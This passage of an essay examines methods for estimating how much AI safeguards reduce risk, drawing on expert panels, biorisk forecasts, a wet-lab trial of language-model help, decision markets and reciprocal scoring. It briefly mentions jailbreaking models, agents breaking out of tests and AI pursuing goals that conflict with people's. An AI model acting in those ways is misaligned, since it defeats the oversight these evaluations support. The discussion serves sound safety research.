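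Suppose an expert answers ten test questions and the truth falls outside the range on three of them. Somebody with honest 90% ranges would do that badly or worse 7% of the time, through bad luck alone. With four misses the figure is 1%, and with five it is 0.2%. In this simplified version, that probability is the expert's *statistical accuracy* score. (The full version also uses the middle value, by checking how often the truth falls in each of the intervals.)

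An expert could pass this test by giving very wide ranges, so there is also an information score, which rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but anyone below a cut-off for accuracy gets no weight. Suppose Ana scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, Ben 0.25 and 2, and Carl 0.001 and 3. Ana and Ben get equal weight. Carl has the narrowest ranges, but he would get only 0.3% of the total weight even without a cut-off.

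Many established specialists do poorly when their accuracy is tested. Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke report that only 87 of 322 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Reputation doesn't identify the accurate ones. A review of six panels found that experts' ratings of each other correlated with years of experience and publications but not with performance. This is a problem for AI governance, where organisers have little besides reputation to go on when they choose a panel.

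### A panel that estimated a world without the problem

One application of the classical model comes close to estimating the effect of a measure. Ocean-going ships entering the Great Lakes through the St Lawrence Seaway have brought invasive species. Colson and Cooke describe how Rothlisberger and colleagues asked nine experts what fishing and water supplies in the lakes would have been worth if those species had never arrived.

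The experts also answered 13 test questions about the lakes in 2006, such as the weight of the commercial fish catch, before the official figures came out. Their accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and only two of the nine experts received any weight in the weighted combination. That combination scored 0.928, compared with 0.044 for a simple average of all nine. This comparison favors the weighted combination because it was scored on the same questions that set its weights.

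The panel put the median loss at about $138 million a year. The simple average gave similar medians, with ranges about a third wider, so the weighting mainly affected how certain the estimate looked. But all 13 test questions were about the lakes as they are, so none tested whether the experts could describe the lakes without the invaders. The estimated loss is the difference between those two conditions.

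### Test questions for AI safeguards

Nobody can look up how many catastrophes an AI audit prevented, so a panel's estimates of that effect can't be checked. Organisers can still test the experts on the separate steps by which an audit would reduce risk, using questions that a specialist can't answer from memory and whose answers will be known within months.

| What the question tests | Possible question |
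|---|---|
| Detection | In an exercise with a flaw planted in a model, how many of 20 audit teams will find it? |
| Correction | Of the faults that outside testers reported to a developer last year, what share did it fix within 90 days? |
| Compliance | How many developers will publish the summary of their first Illinois audit on time? |
| Effect of a technical safeguard | By how much will a new filter lower the success rate of testers who try to get forbidden answers from a model? |

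The last question is the most valuable because experts must estimate an effect to answer it. The testers can attack the same model with the filter on and off, so the organisers will learn within weeks if an expert overrates filters. The same questions could also test a language model standing in for an expert. Experts who work for the developer may already know some of the answers, so the organisers would have to exclude those experts or write different questions for them.

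Ten questions are too few to separate the experts very finely. Someone whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing no more than two, a respectable-looking score. All four questions in the table also concern things that happen often, so an expert could predict filter tests well and still have no idea how often a failed filter leads to mass harm. An organiser could use test questions to choose whose number to use for detection, but the last step of the chain would remain about as uncertain as before.

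### Two safeguards against an engineered epidemic

Few panels have estimated the effect of a named AI safeguard. The largest such study is about biological weapons. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 leading generalist forecasters, for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change under various conditions. Its summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the experts:

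| Condition | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The first safeguard would require developers to keep their most capable models proprietary, so that nobody can download them, and to protect them against *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into giving help it should refuse). Under the second, the major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

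In a world where AI has made influenza easy to synthesise, the two safeguards cut the total risk by 68%, which is equivalent to removing 89% of the risk that AI added. Both figures are correct, but advocates will quote the second and sceptics the first. The study's headline figure is also for the two safeguards together, so a government with the money or votes for only one can't use it to estimate that safeguard's effect.

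Subtracting medians has a trap of its own. Take three invented experts:

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1 points |
| Second expert | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 points |
| Third expert | 5% | 0.4% | 4.6 points |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

The medians fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the real study. The safeguards therefore appear to reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, even though two of the three experts think they would do almost nothing. An organiser can avoid this problem by calculating each expert's reduction first and then taking the median. The answers are also conditional forecasts rather than interventional ones, so they don't isolate the effect of introducing the safeguards.

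The experts did badly on the one part of the study that could be checked against what actually happened. Most expected the listed AI capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and didn't expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025.

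### A safeguard that each expert had to imagine

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader Delphi study, with 272 experts from 37 countries and 24 kinds of risk. In September 2025, for each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once for a business-as-usual future and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations". In October and again in November, they saw charts of the group's answers and the anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. The study had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them.

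Here are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the four risks where the researchers report the largest falls.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |

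The experts' estimates in the first row imply that sensible policy cuts the risk by 9.5 points, or almost half, but this reduction can't be attributed to any particular measure a legislator could vote for. The experts were told only that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks, so the figure is an average over unspecified measures. One expert may have pictured compulsory audits and another a few voluntary pledges. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short on purpose, because they worried that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor experts on a number whose real meaning nobody knew. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

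We can't tell from the differences between the rows which risks are easiest to reduce either. If every expert believed that mitigations halve any risk, a 20% risk would fall by ten points and a 10% risk by five, although both were equally easy to reduce. Saeri and colleagues call this mathematical headroom, and say their design can't distinguish it from a belief that some risks are more tractable or that work on them is already under way. As a rough check, three of the four relative falls are between 43% and 47%, about what we would see if experts took a bit less than half off whatever number they started with. Competition between developers is the exception, but its starting figure of 16.6% has a margin of error of nearly five points each way.

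Expected severity fell by similar amounts for all 24 risks. The study had no equivalent of the placebo edits in the Freeciv tests, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was a response to the word "mitigations".

The probabilities themselves are also hard to accept at face value. Saeri and colleagues note that their panelists are specialists with no record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. A single high estimate can also pull up the reported average. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 60%, the average is 6.9% and the median is 1%. The researchers say they didn't ask which mitigations would work, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on that question.

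### A workshop whose forecasts have started to come due

An older exercise did name the policies it assessed. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, brought together about 20 forecasters and specialists for a two-day workshop. It apparently took place in spring 2023, since the write-up treats that March's open letter calling for a pause in AI development as recent news. The participants started from four scenarios for 2030, listed developments that would make each more likely, and forecast how various policies would change the odds.

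They were most hopeful about two policies. One would restrict APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a model, to stop AI agents from calling on their own underlying models to improve themselves. The other would ban releasing the most powerful models as open source. They put the chance of this kind of self-improvement at 90% without the API restriction, 67% with it, and 60% with both policies.

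If the 23-point gap is a true effect, a campaign that raised the chance of an API restriction from the workshop's 7% to 17% would lower the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points. But the participants' own answers give a reason to doubt that the restriction causes the whole gap. They thought a moderate AI catastrophe would triple the chance of limits on computing power by 2025, from 10% to 30%, so restrictions would often follow a recent catastrophe. They also estimated that limits on computing power would raise the chance of having more than ten leading developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%. This could intensify the race between developers, although the group that discussed it expected the slowdown from the limits to matter more.

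Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the median of five answers is just the middle person's answer. Even if the five were a random sample of all suitable forecasters, the full range from their lowest answer to their highest would have about a 94% chance of containing the wider group's median, and any narrower range would have a lower chance. Metaculus warns against treating the forecasts as authoritative.

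Several of them can now be checked, at least on a plain reading of the questions.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on computing power for training by 2025, if no moderate catastrophe comes first | 10% | No |
| Both candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
| US developers must report large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, under President Biden's order of October 2023, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
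| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes, counting models that companies release for download |
| Three of the largest developers jointly promise to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably yes, in the commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 |

The panel's average Brier score on the first four questions is about 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. More than half of that 0.30 comes from the question about the reporting rule, which arrived within months. Four questions are far too few to conclude that the panel forecasts badly. The answer to the fifth question depends on whether a promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high counts as constraining development, but a 50% forecast scores the same either way.

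None of this tests the most important forecast. The 67% figure assumed a federal API restriction, and there still isn't one, so nobody will be able to check that figure and the 23-point effect will remain as unverified as it was in 2023.

### An experiment the experts could be wrong about

A randomised trial shows what happens both with and without an intervention, so it can test the kind of judgement these panels rely on. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran one in the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models of the time,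 with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone, without written protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The trial bears directly on safeguards. A filter that stops a model from helping novices can't remove more risk than the model's help adds.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2%). Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

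| | Internet only | With language models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

Chance could explain the forecasting error for the internet group. If the true success rate was 12%, five or fewer of the 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. Chance can't explain the error for the other group, because with a true rate of 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people is about one in a million. Most of the forecasters were wrong about how much the models would help.

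Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and virologists came last. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the measure. Virologists far overestimated novices' success rates in general, but they expected the models to multiply the success rate by only 1.3. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks, their best estimate for a typical task was a factor of 1.4. A forecaster estimating the relative reduction in risk from a safeguard might therefore have done better to ask the virologists.

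As that pooled estimate suggests, the trial didn't show that language models are useless. There were only nine successes in total, so the ratio for the main outcome could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all three predicted ratios in the table. People with language models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and those who attended nearly every session did significantly better at growing cells. So although the forecasters were badly wrong about the result, it's somewhat less clear that they were wrong about the underlying effect.

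Taking part didn't make the effect easier to judge. Hong and colleagues found that between the second week and the eighth, participants without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those with the models became less convinced that the models helped.

One trial can't show how well experts predict experiments in general, and other tests had better results. The starfish panel ended up close to the truth. In He's study, the best language model usually got the direction of a policy's effect right, though the findings were probably in its training data. But neither test required predicting the size of a new intervention's effect, which the wet-lab forecasters had to do and anyone forecasting the effect of an AI safeguard would also have to do.

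### How little the estimates of risk moved

Parry and colleagues also asked their panel how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills at least 100,000 or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. That is surprisingly low, because experts in the earlier biorisk study had put the probability at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test, and AI had done so by the time Parry's panel was asked. The panels and the wording of the questions differed, but it looks as though people treated the test as a sign of practical ability when they imagined a model passing it, and gave it less weight once a model had passed.

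Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes were small compared with the disagreement in the first survey, where the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range narrowed in the second survey, after people had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts, but nobody can tell whether the estimates became more accurate.

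The panel's other answers suggest why its estimate shifted so little. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk would be if the trial were repeated in 2026 with various results. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of the people with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These points lie almost on a straight line, which gives a risk of about 0.2% when extended to a success rate of zero. So the panel seems to have thought that most of the present risk comes from sources other than novices with chatbots, such as laboratory accidents or skilled attackers, and that a trial of novices gave it little reason to change that part of its estimate.

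The same line gives a rough estimate of how much a safeguard would reduce risk. If language models would otherwise let 25% of novices succeed, a filter that cut the rate to 5% would lower the annual risk by 0.4 percentage points. If the rate is already 5%, even a perfect filter could lower the risk by only about 0.1 points. The panel expected a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If its members resembled the earlier panel, they had expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did. They also overestimated what novices could do with AI, so it isn't clear whether those two figures are too high or too low. Another trial with current models would replace the 2026 forecast with a measurement.

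## Scoring forecasts of a policy's effect

The trial with laboratory novices could show how wrong its forecasters were because it compared a group that had language models with one that didn't. A national law has no comparison group. Suppose an organiser asks how likely an AI catastrophe is in 2028 if the government has adopted licensing by then, and how likely it is if the government hasn't. One forecaster answers 3% and 4%, and another answers 3% and 30%. If the government adopts licensing, the organiser scores the first question and cancels the second. Both forecasters then get the same score whatever happens in 2028, even though one thinks licensing lowers the risk by one percentage point and the other thinks it lowers it by 27.

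Annulment also gives forecasters less reason to think carefully. If they see a 5% chance that the government will adopt licensing, a mistake in the forecast that assumes licensing lowers their score, on average, by a twentieth as much as it would on a question certain to be scored. Any effort they do make goes into the conditional forecast, which made licensing look harmful in the invented worlds even though it halved the risk there.

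### Rare harms give almost no feedback

Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a forecaster says 0.5%. The mistake raises their expected Brier score by

(0.005 − 0.01)² = 0.000025

If an organiser fined forecasters $1 million per Brier point, a forecaster who put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.5% when it was 1% would pay an average of $25 a year more than one who gave the true figure. In 99 years out of 100 there is no catastrophe, and the mistaken forecaster gets the better score.

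Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a logarithmic score for questions like this. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and it is also a proper rule. When the true risk is 1%, saying "one in a million" worsens the expected score four times as much as saying 0.5% under the Brier rule, but 42 times as much under the logarithmic rule. A forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong gets minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. The logarithmic score therefore penalizes carelessly low probabilities heavily, but only if a catastrophe happens.

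Counting catastrophes with and without a measure is just as slow. Suppose the measure halves the annual risk from 1% to 0.5%. Researchers commonly plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction (a two-sided test). The number of years they need in each arm, meaning with the measure and again without it, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

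where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.005, this is

7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

years in each arm. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant for 47 centuries. The same formula shows how much easier the job gets when the harm is common.

| Risk without the measure | Risk with it | Observations needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
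| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

Rarity also limits what a good track record can show. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments behind the superforecasters' reputation used events that the question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They expect training and selecting forecasters to help less as events become rarer, and say nobody knows where it stops helping.

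### Markets that choose the policy

Economists have looked for ways to pay forecasters when forecasts about the options not chosen are annulled. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance. Robin Hanson proposed extending this to a *decision market*, in which the organiser runs one market for each option, picks the option with the best forecast outcome, and refunds everyone who traded on the others.

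Traders can profit by steering the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash et al., 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power and wants the one more likely to make a profit.

| | Market's forecast of a profit | Expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 67% | 33% |
| Wind | 40% | 40% |

An honest expert would correct the solar forecast to 33%. The company would then choose wind and annul the solar market, so the expert would receive nothing, having made no improvement to the wind forecast. A dishonest expert would make the same correction but also claim falsely that wind has no chance of a profit. The company would then choose solar and never score the claim about wind, so the expert would receive an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

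*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows what would prevent this. It proves that a scoring rule can make honesty the single best strategy if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, however bad its forecast. Suppose the organiser is certain not to choose wind. Two experts who disagree only about wind then have the same expected payment for any given report, because their disagreement never affects a score. No payment rule can therefore make honesty the single best strategy for both of them.

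If every option does have some chance, the remedy is to divide each score by the chance that its option had. An option that the organiser chooses 5% of the time gets a weight of 20. The chance and the weight cancel out:

0.05 × 20 × score = score

The expert's expected payment is therefore the same as in a set of ordinary markets that the organiser is certain to score. In the energy example, suppose the company chooses the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. An honest expert now expects to earn 0.22, all of it for correcting the solar forecast. An expert who lies still expects to earn 0.22 for solar, but also to lose 0.32 for moving the wind forecast from 40% to zero, so they expect to lose 0.10 overall.

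The theorem requires the organiser to sometimes take an option with a worse market forecast, and making this rarer raises the possible payout. An option with a one in 1,000 chance of being chosen gets a weight of 1,000, and Chen and colleagues show that the organiser's worst-case loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to get the same expected payments from ordinary trading. A contract on an option with a 5% chance of being chosen pays $20 if the organiser chooses that option and the event happens, and otherwise pays nothing. Buyers can't lose more than they paid, so the organiser doesn't have to collect debts from them, but they lose their whole stake in at least 19 cases out of 20. Many people would dislike that even if the bet was fair on average, and the proof assumes traders who care only about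 the average.

The proof also does not account for any stake traders have in the decision itself. That is a serious omission for AI policy, because a developer that stands to lose billions under a licensing law could afford to lose a few million dollars on trades that make licensing look useless. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still calls making real decisions with such markets "a hard problem".

A simpler scheme avoids the lottery. The organiser asks one expert which option to choose and pays according to how well things turn out. Chen and colleagues (2014) show that this can work when the decision-maker wants the best average outcome. However, the organiser gets a recommendation but no estimate of the effect. The payment is also a weak incentive when the harm is rare. If an expert gets a $1,000 bonus for a year without a catastrophe, and the right policy lowers the risk from 1% to 0.5%, good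 advice raises their expected bonus by $5.

### Where AI policy could use a lottery

*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) gives construction projects and loans as examples of decisions that are hard to leave partly to chance. A national licensing law would be even harder, because no legislature will accept a 5% chance of passing the bill it thinks is worse just to keep forecasters truthful. A single draw would also provide very little evidence about catastrophic risk. A lottery over many smaller decisions, with the odds fixed in advance, is more promising. It lets each option be chosen in some real cases and removes the difference between the conditional and interventional forecasts.

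On top of the annual audits in Illinois, a regulator with a few skilled inspectors could use a lottery to choose what gets an extra, deeper inspection. Because there are so few companies, the lottery would have to choose among test environments or internal projects. It would work only if officials didn't overrule it whenever a project worried them.

An organiser can score forecasts of the effect directly against such a lottery. If *f* is the forecast effect, δ the true effect and *D* the difference measured between the two groups, then

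expected value of (f − D)² = (f − δ)² + variance of D

Luck adds the same amount to everyone's expected score, so the forecaster closest to the truth still has the best expected score under the rule. Suppose a regulator inspects a random 200 of 400 test environments, and inspection really cuts the share with a serious fault from 20% to 10%. About 87% of the time, a forecaster who predicted a fall of ten percentage points would beat one who predicted a fall of two.

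If a reporting rule can't start for all developers at once, the regulator could randomly choose which ones begin in January and which in July. For six months, it could compare how quickly the two groups fix faults that outsiders report. Developers in the July group might prepare early, which would hide part of the effect. The comparison also wouldn't work for a catastrophe, which would hurt people whichever group the responsible developer was in.

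Developers can use random assignment most easily when they test safeguards, because they have millions of users. A company could give a new filter to a random 5% of accounts and measure how often people get forbidden answers with and without it. Both groups should keep the existing safeguards, since it would be hard to justify removing a filter that is known to work. Determined attackers may open accounts until they find one without the new filter, so the trial would measure the filter's effect on ordinary misuse better than its effect on them.

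Rare failures are difficult to study even with many test runs. At the rate of break-ins Anthropic found in its test runs, showing that a safeguard halves that rate would take about 2.2 million runs with the safeguard and as many without it, and more if one faulty setting can cause several break-ins.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

In *reciprocal scoring*, the organiser divides good forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median, so scoring doesn't require a known outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) developed this version in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can ever settle, including the effects of policies. Their forecasters first predict an outcome in the world as it is, then predict it again assuming that somebody imposes the policy immediately and everything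 else stays the same. This makes the second forecast interventional, so the forecasters don't have to consider why a government might adopt the policy.

The first answer is an ordinary forecast, so it includes the chance that the government will adopt the policy anyway. Suppose a rule would save 40,000 lives and has a 50% chance of adoption. The first answer already includes about 20,000 of those saved lives, so the difference between the two answers shows only half of the rule's effect. The researchers suggest a third question, about a world in which the government doesn't adopt the policy immediately.

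Forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong, and Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small game. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If everyone says zero, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if everyone says 100 million or everyone says 500 million. The prize alone gives them no reason to prefer the answer that took the most work.

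The researchers solve this by supposing that Anna always does the work and that the others know it. Bob and Charlie can then win only by matching her answer, which means doing the work themselves. The argument also requires that the prize is worth the effort and that they believe careful people will all arrive at the same answer. The second condition is hard to meet for AI risk, where careful people's estimates differ by factors of hundreds.

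The paper considers four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest effort, and proposes remedies for each:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A forecaster expects the other team to be biased, and copies the bias | Use only people with strong records |
| A forecaster ignores good evidence that the other team may not have | Use large teams that share what they find |
| Forecasters are lazy | Require visible contributions, and give prizes for well-argued reasons |
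| Friends on different teams agree on their answers | Keep members anonymous, monitor their reasoning and use more than two teams |

For the second problem, the researchers calculate that if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But whoever finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median, which is hardest when the evidence contradicts what the team already thinks.

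### Two tests of the method

The first study tested whether people forecast ordinary events as well under reciprocal scoring as under normal scoring. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding some for reasons such as failing attention checks. Participants answered ten questions about the end of the month, on subjects including COVID-19 cases, oil prices, temperatures and earthquakes. The researchers told one randomly assigned group that the five most accurate forecasters would win $100, and another that the prizes would go to the five whose answers came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group was entered in a lottery for the same prizes.

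The table gives each group's median error, where lower is better. The researchers standardised the errors so that the control group's average is zero.

| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

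On the main measure, the two scored groups performed almost equally well, and both did better than the control group. When the researchers scored the full range of each forecast, the people scored on outcomes did slightly better, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). Both scored groups also spent a few minutes longer on the survey than the control group.

This is good evidence that trying to match an accurate panel makes people about as careful as trying to be right. It is weaker evidence for policy questions, because the superforecasters in this experiment were themselves competing on accuracy, so the people trying to match them were indirectly predicting real outcomes. When two panels estimate the effect of a law, neither panel's estimates are scored against a real outcome.

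The second study had that weakness. In the summer of 2020, the researchers asked two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately imposed each of 13 policies. Two of the policies were bundles, a short-term one that combined compulsory masks, free masks and a stay-at-home order, and a long-term one that combined school closures, contact tracing and a vaccine prize. The forecasters worked for two weeks and couldn't see anyone else's answers for the first four days.

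The paper's appendices give two sets of figures for estimating how many deaths each policy would prevent in 2020. The middle column below shows the median baseline forecast of 285,000 minus the median forecast under the policy. The last column shows the median reduction that the researchers list.

| Policy | Difference between medians | Listed median reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term bundle | 48,812 | 48,000 |
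| Three-week stay-at-home order | 35,000 | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 23,900 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 30,000 | 20,750 |
| Long-term bundle | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Making and distributing masks | 25,000 | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 18,200 | 15,000 |
| $100 billion for testing | 20,000 | 13,500 |
| Closing indoor dining | 18,746 | 10,250 |
| Closing universities | 15,000 | 10,000 |
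| Federal contact tracing | 18,300 | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 12,000 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 15,000 | 0 |

The vaccine prize saves 15,000 lives in one column and none in the other, probably because of the same problem with medians as in the biorisk study. The choice of column also changes the ranking. The ban on gatherings of more than ten people is third in one column and sixth in the other, though the top two are the same in both.

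The forecasters expected the policies' effects to overlap. The listed effects of the three parts of the short-term bundle sum to 64,750 lives saved, but the forecasters estimated that the bundle would save 48,000. The two teams' rankings for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Later research partly supported the ranking. The paper cites a study of 114 areas in Europe which found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that stricter mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Both findings match the forecasts. The forecasters had also ranked contact tracing low, and other studies found little evidence that it reduced deaths. But they had ranked the stay-at-home order above every other single policy, while several studies found weak evidence for such orders. The researchers reply that their version was stricter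 than most of the American orders those studies covered.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* also compared the forecasts with a well-known study of pandemic restrictions and found the ranking "basically okay", again apart from stay-at-home orders. It suggests that the forecasters counted the full effect of a stay-at-home order, while the scientists counted only what it adds to other restrictions. It also points out that the forecasters could have found the same study and copied its results. They did use published epidemiological models, so their agreement with later research may be partly due to reading the same work as the researchers.

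### When both teams make the same mistake

The obvious objection to reciprocal scoring is that two teams can agree on something false. The COVID-19 study includes a direct test, because the forecasters also predicted total deaths, which people could later count. For 2020, the median forecast was 285,000 deaths in the United States, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000. Forecasters also estimated a total that deaths had only a 5% chance of exceeding, and their median answer was 300,000. The actual number had almost reached 317,000 by 29 September.

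That error may have been hard to avoid in the summer of 2020, but reciprocal scoring did not reveal it. A forecaster who predicted 400,000 deaths for 2021 would have lost money to colleagues who predicted 110,000. The ranking of the policies could still be right. If every policy prevents a fixed percentage of deaths, tripling the baseline triples all the effects without changing their order, though the estimated number of lives each policy saves would still be wrong by a factor of three.

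The incentive can be written down. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about the truth, with weight *a*, and about the prize for matching the others, with weight *b*. If she believes the true value is *T* and expects the others to say *M*, her best answer is

(aT + bM) / (a + b)

In the researchers' model, everyone's evidence is unbiased, so a forecaster who knows only her own evidence expects the others' estimates to centre on hers. *T* and *M* are then equal, and she reports her true belief. Now suppose she discovers that everyone has relied on a flawed study. The better she understands the others' mistake, the more she gains by repeating it. For example, if she thinks audits reduce risk by 10%, expects the others to say 30%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should answer 25%.

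Some of the COVID-19 forecasters seem to have behaved this way. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by only 15% on average. But seven people also gave the reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four had expected the other team to be biased.

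The novice trial shows how far reciprocal scores could depart from accuracy. With a similar second panel, a forecaster who repeated the group's median of 27% would have earned close to full marks, while one who said 5%, which was almost exactly right, would have earned very little.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions", and that this problem is worse for policy effects than for other questions because there is no outcome to check against. They want researchers to treat scores based on agreement with caution and to keep comparing them with outcomes where those exist. An organiser could do this for policy effects by including some that are already known but unpublished, from lotteries like the ones above or from forked simulations. If the two teams agree as closely on the effects they get wrong as on those they get right, their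 agreement on a new AI law deserves little weight.

Choosing teams that are likely to make different mistakes would also help. One might consist of AI security researchers and the other of people who have inspected factories or audited banks. Agreement between them would be more informative than agreement between two teams from the same community, who have probably read the same papers.

### Scoring on nearer outcomes

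An organiser who wants to score forecasts against real outcomes can ask about things that happen sooner and more often than catastrophes. For the Illinois audits, these might include whether developers publish their summaries on time (compliance), how many agents break out of tests (incident rates), and how often a model gives forbidden answers to professional testers (evaluation results). These questions can all resolve within a year or two, and many involve probabilities between 10% and 90%, the range where forecasters have shown skill.

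The organiser has to decide which of them matter. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest asking a panel how likely the distant harm would be if an early event happened and if it didn't, and then calculating

|average forecast if it happens − average forecast if it doesn't| / average spread of the forecasts in each case

The ratio's denominator includes a small constant, which prevents division by zero. A high ratio means that the event would change people's forecasts and that they agree about how. Suppose a panel puts catastrophic risk at 2% if auditors find most of the flaws planted in a test model and at 4% if they don't, with a typical spread of one percentage point. The ratio is then 2. If the forecasts are 2.9% when developers publish their summaries on time and 3.1% when they don't, with the same spread, the ratio is 0.2. The paper gives the Red Sox winning the World Series as an example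 of a useless early event.

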